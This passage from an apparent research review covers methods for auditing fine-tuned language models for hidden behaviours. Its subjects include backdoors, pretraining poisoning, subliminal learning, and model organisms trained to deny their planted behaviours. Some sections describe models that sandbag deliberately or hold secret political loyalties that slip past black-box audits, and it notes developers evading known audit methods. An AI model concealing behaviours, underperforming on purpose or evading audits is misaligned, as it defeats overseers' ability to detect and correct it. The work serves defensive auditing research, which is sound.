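Petrowitsch et al. and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* also found that a developer who knows which family of methods an auditor relies on can evade those methods.

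### Harmless fine-tunes as a threshold

Harmless fine-tunes can also help an auditor decide how high a suspicion score must be before it counts. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used them this way in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, where they tried to catch customers who fine-tune an AI company's models to remove the safeguards. Such customers can use training data in which each line looks innocent.

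The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI models with eight such attacks and five harmless datasets. Claude Sonnet 4 then audited each of the 13 models 20 times. It could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a benchmark of harmful requests and write code. Each audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10.

With all these tools and a threshold of 9, one of the 100 audits of harmless models raised a false alarm, and the agent detected the attack in 90 of 160 audits (56.2%). A threshold strict enough to eliminate that false alarm would have lowered the detection rate to 6.2%. Repeating the audit made the scores steadier. In a version with fewer tools, the detection rate with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4% when one agent reviewed ten earlier audits before giving a final score.

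The 1% false positive rate applies to audits of these five models. It gives little idea of how often a sixth harmless model would trigger an alarm, because repeated audits of the same five models don't show how much other models vary. An auditor who wants a 1% false alarm rate across models would need on the order of a hundred different harmless models.

The auditor's choice of harmless models also matters. Egler and colleagues deliberately included difficult ones, such as a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri and another fine-tuned on insecure code written for teaching. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or useful. The agent was right to notice this, but nobody had attacked the model. Easier models would have allowed a lower threshold and made the agent look better than it was.

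With access to the training data alone, which outsiders rarely have, the agent detected 23.1% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. When it could only question the models before and after fine-tuning, it detected 1.4%. With questioning alone, a randomly chosen attack audit would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is a poor result for the setup most like an outside audit, although the agent's investigations were short, at around 20 turns.

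### AuditBench

Many recent papers test their methods on the model organisms in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* has 56 models, all fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with 14 hidden behaviors among them. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, another subtly favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another flatters every user.

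Each behavior appears in four models. Two learned it from chat transcripts in which an assistant demonstrates it, and two from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train every model not to confess to its behavior, so that an auditor couldn't discover it just by asking.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behavior. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, in which another model writes varied openings for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Behaviors were much easier to identify in models trained on documents than in those trained on transcripts. For the most difficult group, trained on transcripts and given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary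 chat by more than about two percentage points.

The standard agent has no reference model, and this sometimes misled it. One tool alters the investigated model's activations to make it more honest. Models altered this way often confessed to misconduct that nobody had trained into them, the agent pursued those false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. It would have been useful to apply the same alteration to Llama without the planted behavior, since any confession that also appears there is unrelated to that behavior.

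A comparison with the original model can also show whether an organism is fit for testing. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench organisms based on Qwen 3 14B against the plain Qwen model before using them. Under criteria fixed in advance, an organism had to show its behavior in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to elicit it. It also had to show the behavior more often than plain Qwen, with the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 passed. If a method misses the behavior in one of the other six, the cause may be the organism rather than the method.

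### An unrelated reference model

A method called perplexity differencing has outperformed every tool in the original benchmark on AuditBench. The choice of reference model hardly seems to matter for this method, which raises an awkward question about controls.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text $y$:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i}\log p(y_i\,|\,y_{<i})\Big)$$

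In this method, the suspect model continues about 10,000 three-token openings from ordinary web pages or code, for up to 100 tokens each. A reference model then scores the same texts, and the auditor reads those with the largest difference in perplexity, $\text{PPL}_{\text{ref}}(y) - \text{PPL}_{\text{suspect}}(y)$. A large positive difference means that the suspect gives the text a higher probability than the reference does. For example, if the suspect gave every token of a text a probability of 50% and the reference gave it 5%, the perplexities would be 2 and 20, and the difference would be 18.

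In tests on 76 model organisms with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters, the top-ranked texts revealed what the organism had learned in the vast majority of cases. Backdoors often appeared without their triggers, and if the planted output was a fixed sentence, that sentence usually ranked first. An AuditBench agent that could read the top-ranked texts identified the hidden behavior in 73% of cases on average.

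The reference was normally the model from which the organism had been fine-tuned, but the developers got nearly the same results with OLMo 3 7B Instruct, a much smaller chat model from a different organization with different pretraining. Llama and OLMo must differ in thousands of ordinary ways, and those differences did not hide the planted behavior. An auditor who has no fine-tunes of the right base can therefore use a small, unrelated chat model as the reference for this kind of comparison.

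This doesn't make same-base controls unnecessary, because the experiment had no ordinary post-training changes for them to control for. The AuditBench organisms started as finished chat models, so their "base" already included all the ordinary post-training, and each was then trained to have one unusual behavior.

The strangeness of the planted output probably helped too. Almost any language model will assign low probability to a text about gardening that turns into repeated declarations of hatred. A slight preference in policy advice is harder to identify as planted, because two chat models with no planted behavior may well give different policy advice. One unrelated model isn't enough to measure how much such models vary.

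Unlike a same-base control, OLMo can't inherit anything hidden in the audited base model, so it makes sense to use both kinds of reference. If something looks strange with OLMo as the reference but normal with every fine-tune of the same base, it probably comes from the base or from ordinary post-training of it. If it looks strange with all of them, the developer's own post-training is the likelier source.

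Another approach does not need the original model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests a technique that exaggerates differences in token probabilities, much like logit amplification. The technique still worked on AuditBench when a model with a safety prompt replaced the original model as the reference. This result seems to depend on the planted behavior conflicting with what the safety-prompted model would write, so the approach would be less useful for a preference that looks harmless.

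The same paper's second technique keeps only the strongest direction in each weight difference. It greatly improved results on AuditBench models trained on documents but did little for those trained on transcripts. Before trying it on a commercial chat model, an auditor would probably have to remove the directions that the controls share.

### Organisms that leak

Perplexity differencing works because most model organisms leak traces of the planted behavior into contexts where it isn't supposed to appear. The whale model from Petrowitsch and colleagues never mentioned whales in its answers to ordinary prompts, but Diff Mining ranked "whale" first on text without the trigger.

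Leakage helps every method that uses ordinary text, whether it compares answers, probabilities or activations. It also makes the choice of reference less important, because a strong signal is detectable with almost any reference. If real hidden behaviors leak less than planted ones, published detection rates are too optimistic, and so is the finding that OLMo can replace the true base model as the reference.

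A model may leak a behavior less if the behavior came from less concentrated training. In AuditBench, half of the transcripts used to teach a behavior demonstrate it, and the documents used to train other models are about almost nothing else. Such concentrated training pushes the whole model toward the subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into their fine-tuning data, the trace in the activations faded quickly. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tunes may be easier to audit than models in which a bad behavior emerged more diffusely.

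The perplexity differencing paper suggests using the method to screen model organisms. If prompting with a few thousand random openings reveals the planted behavior, the organism is a poor stand-in for a model that hides something well. Models that the UK's AI Security Institute trained to underperform on purpose pass this test. The method did not reveal their deliberate underperformance, and in one of them it found only a decoy trait, an overuse of double negatives.

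### Side effects instead of the planted behavior

A method can also fail by finding real differences unrelated to the planted behavior. Google DeepMind built diffing agents, which are language models that question two other models, form a hypothesis about how the two differ, and test it with new prompts. Each agent gets up to ten rounds of questions, and the researchers ran 50 agents on each pair of models, giving every agent a different starting prompt.

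They first checked for false alarms by giving the agents two copies of the same model. The agents rarely reported a difference. This is a sensible minimum test, but it measures only sampling noise, not the real differences between harmless models made with different recipes.

In another test, the researchers altered a model's answers in subtle ways, for example by changing the indentation of its Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. Agents with a reference did better than those without one on almost every combination of trigger and behavior. In the indentation example, a diffing agent noticed the change but didn't work out the trigger. An agent that could question only the altered model reported instead that every dog and cat in the model's stories was called Barnaby, a habit the unaltered model presumably had too.

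The agents failed to find the planted behavior in the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman, as had the comparisons of answers described earlier. The agents reported that the model wrote short, plain paragraphs, left code unformatted, and was less likely to mention being an AI when a user raised a safety problem. The researchers checked several of these findings and confirmed them, but none of the agents' findings concerned the user's gender. Perplexity differencing did little better, with no clear sign of the behavior in its top 100 texts.

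Google DeepMind attributes the problem to the model organism, whose training also made its answers short, and suspects that many other organisms have similar side effects. A matched control would help. It could be the same Gemma model fine-tuned on equally short answers without any assumption about gender. Both models would then give short answers, so the auditor could ignore the brevity. Independent fine-tunes would help only if some of them also happened to give short answers. A real developer's model will have side effects too, and they may be far more noticeable than any hidden behavior.

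### Secret loyalties

In the most discouraging experiment, Lamerton and Roger (2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to serve one politician. If a user expresses extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the models encourage the user to act. Otherwise they behave like normal assistants.

The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the condition and in at most 1% of those where the user's views would have benefited a different politician. On ordinary conversations, the fine-tuned models' probabilities were nearly the same as the original models', so they showed little sign of the leakage that makes other model organisms easy to detect.

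The researchers audited the models with five questioning techniques, such as asking about loyalties directly or writing the start of a confession for the model to finish. An auditor who didn't know the politician's name detected nothing, even after learning what kind of user triggers the behavior. Knowing the name raised the detection rate to at most 17% for any technique on the three models. The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds longer conversations. When Petri wasn't given the name, the loyal models' scores were close to those of the original Qwen models.

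The original models were essential for interpreting the results. When Petri was given both the politician and the condition, the loyal 1.5B model produced the behavior in 40% of 20 conversations. But the original 1.5B model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, apparently because a small model under pressure will encourage almost anything. The 40% rate therefore doesn't show that the model was trained to be loyal.

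Changing the politician's name was a better test. With both facts known, the questioning techniques elicited the behavior from the 7B model 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. This test requires no second model, but the auditor needs a suspect name to start from. Controls have the same limitation, because although they can show that a suspicious answer is ordinary, the auditor has nothing to compare if none of the prompts brings out the loyalty.

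Lamerton and Roger also trained 7B models on data in which the planted examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125%, compared with about 65% in the main experiment. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the relevant conversations, but even an auditor who knew the politician's name got at most one revealing answer out of 30 with any technique. The samples are small, but they suggest that experiments with a large share of planted data make auditing look easier than it is. Having a language model read a sample of the training data did expose the loyalty, even at the low shares, but an outside auditor of a commercial chat model usually can't do this.

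## How much harmless fine-tunes of one base differ

If two honestly trained chat models on the same base usually differ by 10 points on some measurement, a residual of 8 points is not evidence of anything unusual. Few studies have measured this background variation directly, but some have compared a developer's chat model with an independent fine-tune of the same base, and others have varied one part of the training at a time.

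### Official chat models beside independent ones

The closest comparison is in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), which examined three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Meta's Instruct model and the Tulu 3 checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning.

To find where each model stores facts, the researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the model's activations from the true statement into its processing of the false one, one layer and token at a time, and recorded where this pushed its output toward "TRUE". The resulting maps were nearly identical, with each chat model's map having a correlation of about 0.98 or more with the base model's on seven sets of statements. The three models also represented truth and falsehood along similar directions. A classifier built from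 the base model's activations worked on the chat models about as well as classifiers built from their own, differing by less than four percentage points.

Instruct and Tulu refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate (98% and 99%, compared with 21% for the base), but they responded differently to changes in their activations. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model, which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing that direction from each model's activations cut Instruct's refusals to 1%, but Tulu's only to 79%. When they added the base model's refusal direction, Tulu refused 85% of harmless requests and Instruct refused 8%.

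An auditor who compared answers would therefore find almost no difference in refusals, but one who compared activations could find a large difference in the very mechanism that a jailbreak backdoor would alter, although nothing suggests that either model has a backdoor. Some of this difference may come from the training stages, since this Tulu checkpoint had no preference training or reinforcement learning. The refusal rates are also crude, because Du and colleagues counted any answer that began with a phrase such as "I can't" as a refusal.

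*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared two fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B with the base model. One was Meta's own chat model, and the other was Vicuna, which outside researchers had trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Each chat model wrote answers, and the researchers checked how highly the base ranked each token in those answers. The base would have chosen the same token as Llama 2 Chat 77.7% of the time. For both chat models, only 5% to 7% of the tokens were outside the base's top three. These were often the same words, such as "However", "cannot" and "Here". The chat models differed most from the base at the start of an answer.

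This suggests that much of ordinary post-training is a shared change of style. But Lin and colleagues did not measure how much the two lists of words overlapped. A fine-tune of Mistral had similar words on its list, so these words seem typical of chat training in general rather than specific to Llama 2.

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, looked for the kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. They compared Llama 2 7B Chat and the DPO version of OLMo 2 7B with their bases. Both chat models were worse at predicting general text, with perplexity rising from 9.9 to 13.9 for Llama and from 9.8 to 12.8 for OLMo. Both were better at predicting conversational phrases and common multi-word constructions. Llama Chat also improved on narrative style and web markup, and OLMo on set phrases such as "have a word with". The two chat models differ in both base and recipe, so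 the study can't show which caused the changes they didn't share.

### Training data and the models that wrote it

The Tulu team retrained its supervised 8B model four times, leaving out one type of data each time, and found that the effect of a dataset can be narrow.

| Data left out | Most affected benchmark | Score with the data | Score without it | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 60.1 |
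| Real users' conversations | AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 58.9 |
| Prompts written for invented characters | Following precise instructions | 72.8 | 53.6 | 58.6 |
| Mathematics | Grade-school mathematics | 76.2 | 64.1 | 58.2 |
| Safety | Safety | 93.1 | 74.7 | 58.0 |

The overall average fell by only one or two points each time, but a single skill fell by up to 19. A large residual in one skill may therefore mean only that the developer had more or less of one kind of data. Datasets also have unintended effects. For example, leaving out the users' conversations raised the safety score by two points.

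Much of the data in open recipes consists of answers by other chat models, so the new model learns partly by imitating them, which researchers call distillation. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one copy of the Qwen 2.5 7B base on answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and another on answers from Gemma 2 9B Instruct. The prompts came from the same collection, and these two harmless fine-tunes differed only in which model had written their training answers. A classifier could tell which copy had written a given answer 98.9% of the time.

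In the reverse experiment, training two different bases, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues reduced the classifier's accuracy from 96.5% to 59.8% (guessing would give 50%). The teacher therefore seems to affect style more than the base does. ChatGPT was presumably much larger than either student, but the experiment did not test whether the teacher's size matters.

Many open recipes use the same teacher models, such as GPT-4o, so a developer's model that learned from other teachers would stand out in style for a harmless reason. The auditor should therefore choose controls that started from the same base but learned from different teachers.

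### Chat models are easy to tell apart

Classifiers can distinguish almost any two chat models. Sun, Yin and colleagues trained one on 10,000 answers from each model. Given a new answer, it identified which of five commercial systems (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) had written it 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For four open chat models from different developers, accuracy was 96.3%.

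The models differ in more than formatting. For the commercial systems, the classifier was still 88.9% accurate when the researchers removed punctuation and shuffled the words of each answer, and 91.4% accurate when another language model paraphrased the answers. Accuracy fell to 58.1% when that model summarized them instead, and was about 50% when the classifier saw only the first token. The classifier did only slightly better than guessing when it had to separate answers that a single model had written with different sampling settings. It was right in at most 60% of those cases, where guessing would give 50%.

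Therefore, a classifier's ability to separate the developer's model from every control is not a sign of tampering, and even high accuracy doesn't show that the model is unusually different. If a classifier can tell the controls from each other 98.9% of the time, its accuracy on a model with a hidden slant can be at most 1.1 percentage points higher.

A classifier could still help an auditor find leads. The auditor could have another model summarize all the answers, then check on which topics the classifier can still identify the developer's model. Summarizing removes much of the style, but it may also remove a subtle slant.

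### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

The number of weights that change depends heavily on the type of training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared released checkpoints from before and after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which in this paper includes preference methods such as DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% unchanged. The DPO stage of Tulu 3 8B left 81.4% unchanged.

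The number of weights that change seems to depend mainly on the training text rather than the algorithm. If the text resembles what the model would already write, few weights need to change. Supervised fine-tuning of a model on a selection of its own answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged.

Rounding also limits which weights change. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* explains that this format loses any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight.

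A weight of 0.02, for example, has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, and the low learning rates of reinforcement learning keep most updates below that size. The same 2026 paper cites a finding that the effect disappears when all the training uses 32-bit numbers. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning does tend to avoid the weights that contribute most to a matrix's main directions, and that rounding only makes this tendency more visible. Whichever explanation is right, an auditor who counts changed weights should first make sure that all the models use the same number format.

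Two reinforcement learning runs on the same starting model change many of the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. But the direction of the changes can still differ. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning diverge from each other, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning share their main directions of change.

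When an auditor removes the directions that all the controls share, the procedure should work fairly well for the supervised part of post-training and poorly for reinforcement learning. A developer's model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning will probably leave a sizable residual in the weights even if it is harmless.

### Random seeds

Two runs can differ even if their data and settings are identical, because the random seed changes details such as the order of the examples. The benchmark averages for Tulu 3 8B hardly varied between seeds, but narrower measurements can vary much more. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on Dolly, an instruction dataset, with five different seeds. The harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, the widest range in the experiment.

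Larger models also vary from run to run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Two scored about 76 and the third 68.7, a bigger difference than any change to the data or recipe had produced. By the paper's estimate, confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40.

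All three models always reasoned in Greek, and at similar length, but the share of answers missing the final line that the prompt had asked for ranged from 3% to 41%. The auditor therefore needs a separate estimate of background variation for each measurement, because a 20-point gap that is ordinary for missing final lines would be remarkable for the language of the reasoning.

### Why the base must be the same

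A control built on a different base model also differs in pretraining, which can have larger effects than post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model to choose an allocation, with or without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%.

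Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups and near 0 for arbitrary ones, was 0.10 when the models were grouped by base and 0.03 when they were grouped by data. Both scores are low, so the base was far from the only influence. Fine-tunes of Llama 2 and Mistral made by others showed the same pattern. Different traits evidently have different sources, since writing style in the classifier experiments depended mainly on the teacher.

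In the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards*, researchers rewarded models at random during reinforcement learning. According to a later review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The same training had little effect on Llama and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One theory is that the training algorithm reinforced a habit of reasoning in code that Qwen had picked up in pretraining. Another is that the test problems were already in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition. A third theory is that random rewards can help any sufficiently strong model. *Exploration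 vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that the experiments used different setups, and that Qwen-Math's initial score depends heavily on the prompt format.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives more controlled evidence that the starting model matters. When two starting versions of OLMo 2 were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, one changed more than the other.

Suppose an auditor used Llama fine-tunes as controls for a Qwen model that had gone through such training. The auditor would find a gain of about 20 points in mathematics that no control shared, and might conclude that the developer had secretly trained the chat model on the test. A Qwen control trained with the same rewards would show a similar gain, so most of the difference between the model and its control would disappear.

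Two bases with similar average scores may not be interchangeable. Tjuatja and Neubig found more distinct differences between the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 bases, whose perplexities differ by less than 0.1, than between either base and its chat version.

### Comparing the controls with each other

An auditor can estimate the background variation, or noise floor, by comparing the controls with each other. If the developer's model is typically no further from the controls than they are from each other, its residual is unremarkable. Five controls make ten pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each control is in four of them, so one odd control can raise the floor considerably.

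The auditor also has to compare like with like. Suppose the recipe effects of all the models are independent and have the same standard deviation, $\sigma$. For an innocent developer's model and $k$ controls, the standard deviations are

$$\text{SD}(\text{control}_i - \text{control}_j) = \sigma\sqrt{2}, \qquad \text{SD}(\text{chat} - \text{mean control}) = \sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/k}$$

With five controls, the gap between two controls has a standard deviation of $1.41\sigma$, and the residual has a standard deviation of $1.10\sigma$. An auditor who used the gaps between pairs of controls to set the threshold for a residual would set it about 29% too high and could miss a residual that should be flagged. Comparing each control with the average of the other four is better because it gives a standard deviation of $1.12\sigma$, almost the same as the residual's.

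An auditor whose controls were five models trained with the same recipe but different seeds would set the floor too low. For the supervised Tulu 3 8B model, changing the seed moved the benchmark average much less than leaving out one type of data did. Controls trained with different recipes capture both kinds of variation, because each also has its own seed.

Adding more varied controls can make a deliberate change harder to detect. If one of them has had almost no safety training, the controls will differ so much in their refusals that the auditor could miss a deliberate weakening of refusals in the developer's model. The auditor can reduce this problem by reporting the result with and without that control.

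Another remedy is to imitate whatever the developer has disclosed about its post-training, but this can be imprecise. Itzhak and colleagues retrained the OLMo and T5 bases on the same published data as the original chat models. Averaged over three seeds, the new models' bias scores correlated with the originals' at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The researchers consider the original patterns largely preserved, but at these correlations the retrained models' scores account for only about 24% and 35% of the variation in the originals'.

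A more exact repetition would probably come closer, because they used LoRA to save money and, for T5, only 350,000 of the 15 million examples. But they had the actual data, while an auditor will usually have only a few paragraphs about it in a technical report.

### What open recipes cannot reproduce

Some ordinary differences will remain no matter how many open controls the auditor adds. If private user conversations or paid raters made the developer's model friendlier or more cautious than any open model, that difference would stay in the residual.

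Training length is also hard to match. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning for more than 8,000 steps, while the largest Tulu 3 model had 75 steps. Counting changed weights would not show this difference, because R1-Zero kept 86% of its weights unchanged, about the same share as models with far shorter training.

Open data also covers many languages and topics poorly, including some politically sensitive ones. Controls that have learned nothing about how an assistant should answer in a certain language may behave much like the base in that language. The subtraction then removes little of the ordinary change, and the auditor is in effect comparing the developer's model with its base. To check for this, the auditor can measure how far the controls have moved from the base on prompts in that language. If they have hardly moved, a large residual there is weak evidence of anything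 beyond ordinary post-training.

The auditor could train extra controls on data in the neglected language, but these may have their own peculiarities. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss to work in Greek, and 70% of the model's Greek answers lacked the requested final line. Additional training on the format reduced this to 26%, still the highest rate among the released models.

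## Traits that the controls can inherit

Gaps in open recipes leave harmless differences in the residual. If a control also has the hidden behavior, the subtraction removes that behavior from the residual, which is the opposite error and harder to notice. A control can get the behavior from the base model, which it shares with the developer's chat model, or from its own training data, if the developer's chat model helped produce that data.

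### Behaviors planted in pretraining

The shared base would matter less if ordinary post-training erased anything planted in it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether it does by pretraining models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. For each poisoned model, 0.1% of the pretraining tokens came from documents that taught one of four unwanted behaviors. The researchers then trained the models further with clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

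Three of the four behaviors survived post-training. The first was a backdoor that made the model write gibberish when the prompt contained a trigger string. After post-training, it still worked on up to 100% of prompts, and without the trigger the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones. The second was a backdoor that made the model repeat the private text in its prompt. The third had no trigger and made the model favor one side in 100 comparisons. Half were between products, such as two brands of printer, and half were about facts, where the favored answer was always wrong. The fourth, a backdoor for complying with harmful requests, did not measurably survive.

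This pattern makes sense if post-training mostly changes the behaviors it targets. Safety training directly opposes harmful compliance, but hardly any chat dataset corrects a preference for a brand of printer. The researchers also suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the fourth behavior properly. In either case, controls could easily inherit a subtle preference from the base model.

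The gibberish backdoor survived post-training even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A similar gibberish backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

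Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor. The two studies together therefore do not show that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a finished chat model.

Both studies assume that the attacker is an outsider who puts documents on the web. A developer could more easily plant something in its own base model, because it controls the whole training corpus.

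*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor planted during pretraining in models that operate a computer's command line. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in a post-training pipeline modeled on Olmo 3. It was strongest in the largest model, with 4 billion parameters. Models with clean pretraining never showed the behavior.

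The backdoor was barely detectable in the base models, which had not yet learned the chat format, and became apparent only after supervised fine-tuning. An auditor who compared such a chat model only with its base would wrongly conclude that post-training had introduced the backdoor. Controls fine-tuned from the same base can correct this mistake, because they would probably respond to the trigger too. But the auditor would have to look at the controls' own answers as well as the residual, because the behavior would cancel out in the residual.

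### A slant from state-coordinated media

A base model can also have a slant that nobody deliberately planted. One example comes from *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, which *Nature* accepted in 2026. They continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B separately on three kinds of Chinese text: government-scripted news articles, other articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and general web text. They then gave each resulting model standard post-training in English.

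The researchers then gave the models 144 Chinese-language prompts about China. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text had the same effect, but weaker. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

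The English post-training had not removed the slant. If an auditor fine-tuned a Chinese developer's base model on mostly English open data to make controls, they might well keep a similar slant. The subtraction would then correctly show that the developer's post-training had not added the slant, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude from the small residual that the chat model was neutral.

State-coordinated text is common in web data. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for documents that shared long passages with state-coordinated articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

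### Training data from other chat models

Even if the base model is clean, a control can acquire the behavior during its own post-training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that language models now write training data for other models, filter it, and judge which answers are better. Some of a control's data can come from models made by the developer under audit, as some of Tulu 3's came from Meta's Llama models.

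The simplest form of contamination is imitation. If the developer's chat model disparages a politician and its answers end up in an open dataset, a control trained on that dataset learns to do the same. The auditor can't rely on the rest of the dataset to dilute such examples. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on data that included poisoned examples, the backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

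An auditor who suspects that a trait involves a particular politician can search the data for the name and delete the offending answers, but this may not be enough, because a model can also pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

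1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) telling it that it loves cats. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which is a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the system prompt.
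4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, a student trained on 25,800 such lists answered "cat" 87% of the time.

One explanation is that the instruction to love cats also slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to generate. Since the student has the same weights, the easiest way for it to learn this tendency may be to change in a similar direction, which also makes it favor cats. Cloud and colleagues' theoretical analysis supports this explanation under certain conditions, but researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

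The signal can be very simple. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced all the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn according to how often the teacher had started a list with each number. A reader would see nothing about animals in these lists, but they preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

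#### Backdoors and skills

A backdoor can transfer in the same way as a harmless trait such as a fondness for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher with 9 billion parameters to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name, which it did 95.5% of the time. They then trained students on number lists that contained no names or French. On average, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never on prompts with a man's name or no name.

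Those students had learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text alone. Open datasets usually contain only text. A student trained on the text needed a dataset 50 times as large, with 4.5 million lists, and at the end of training it answered 8.5% of the relevant prompts in French.

In a more practical test, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, had it write ordinary answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed anything about letters or spelling. A student trained on the rest improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in a variant of the experiment. A control student trained on the same instructions, with answers from the original model, scored 26.6%, so the improvement came from the teacher and not the instructions.

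#### Why a shared base matters

Most evidence suggests that subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model, which has a different base, on the letter-counting teacher's answers, its accuracy was 9.5%, almost the same as its control's 9.3%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

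Tang and colleagues found weaker transfer between different models. The table shows the share of their students that favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the median increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
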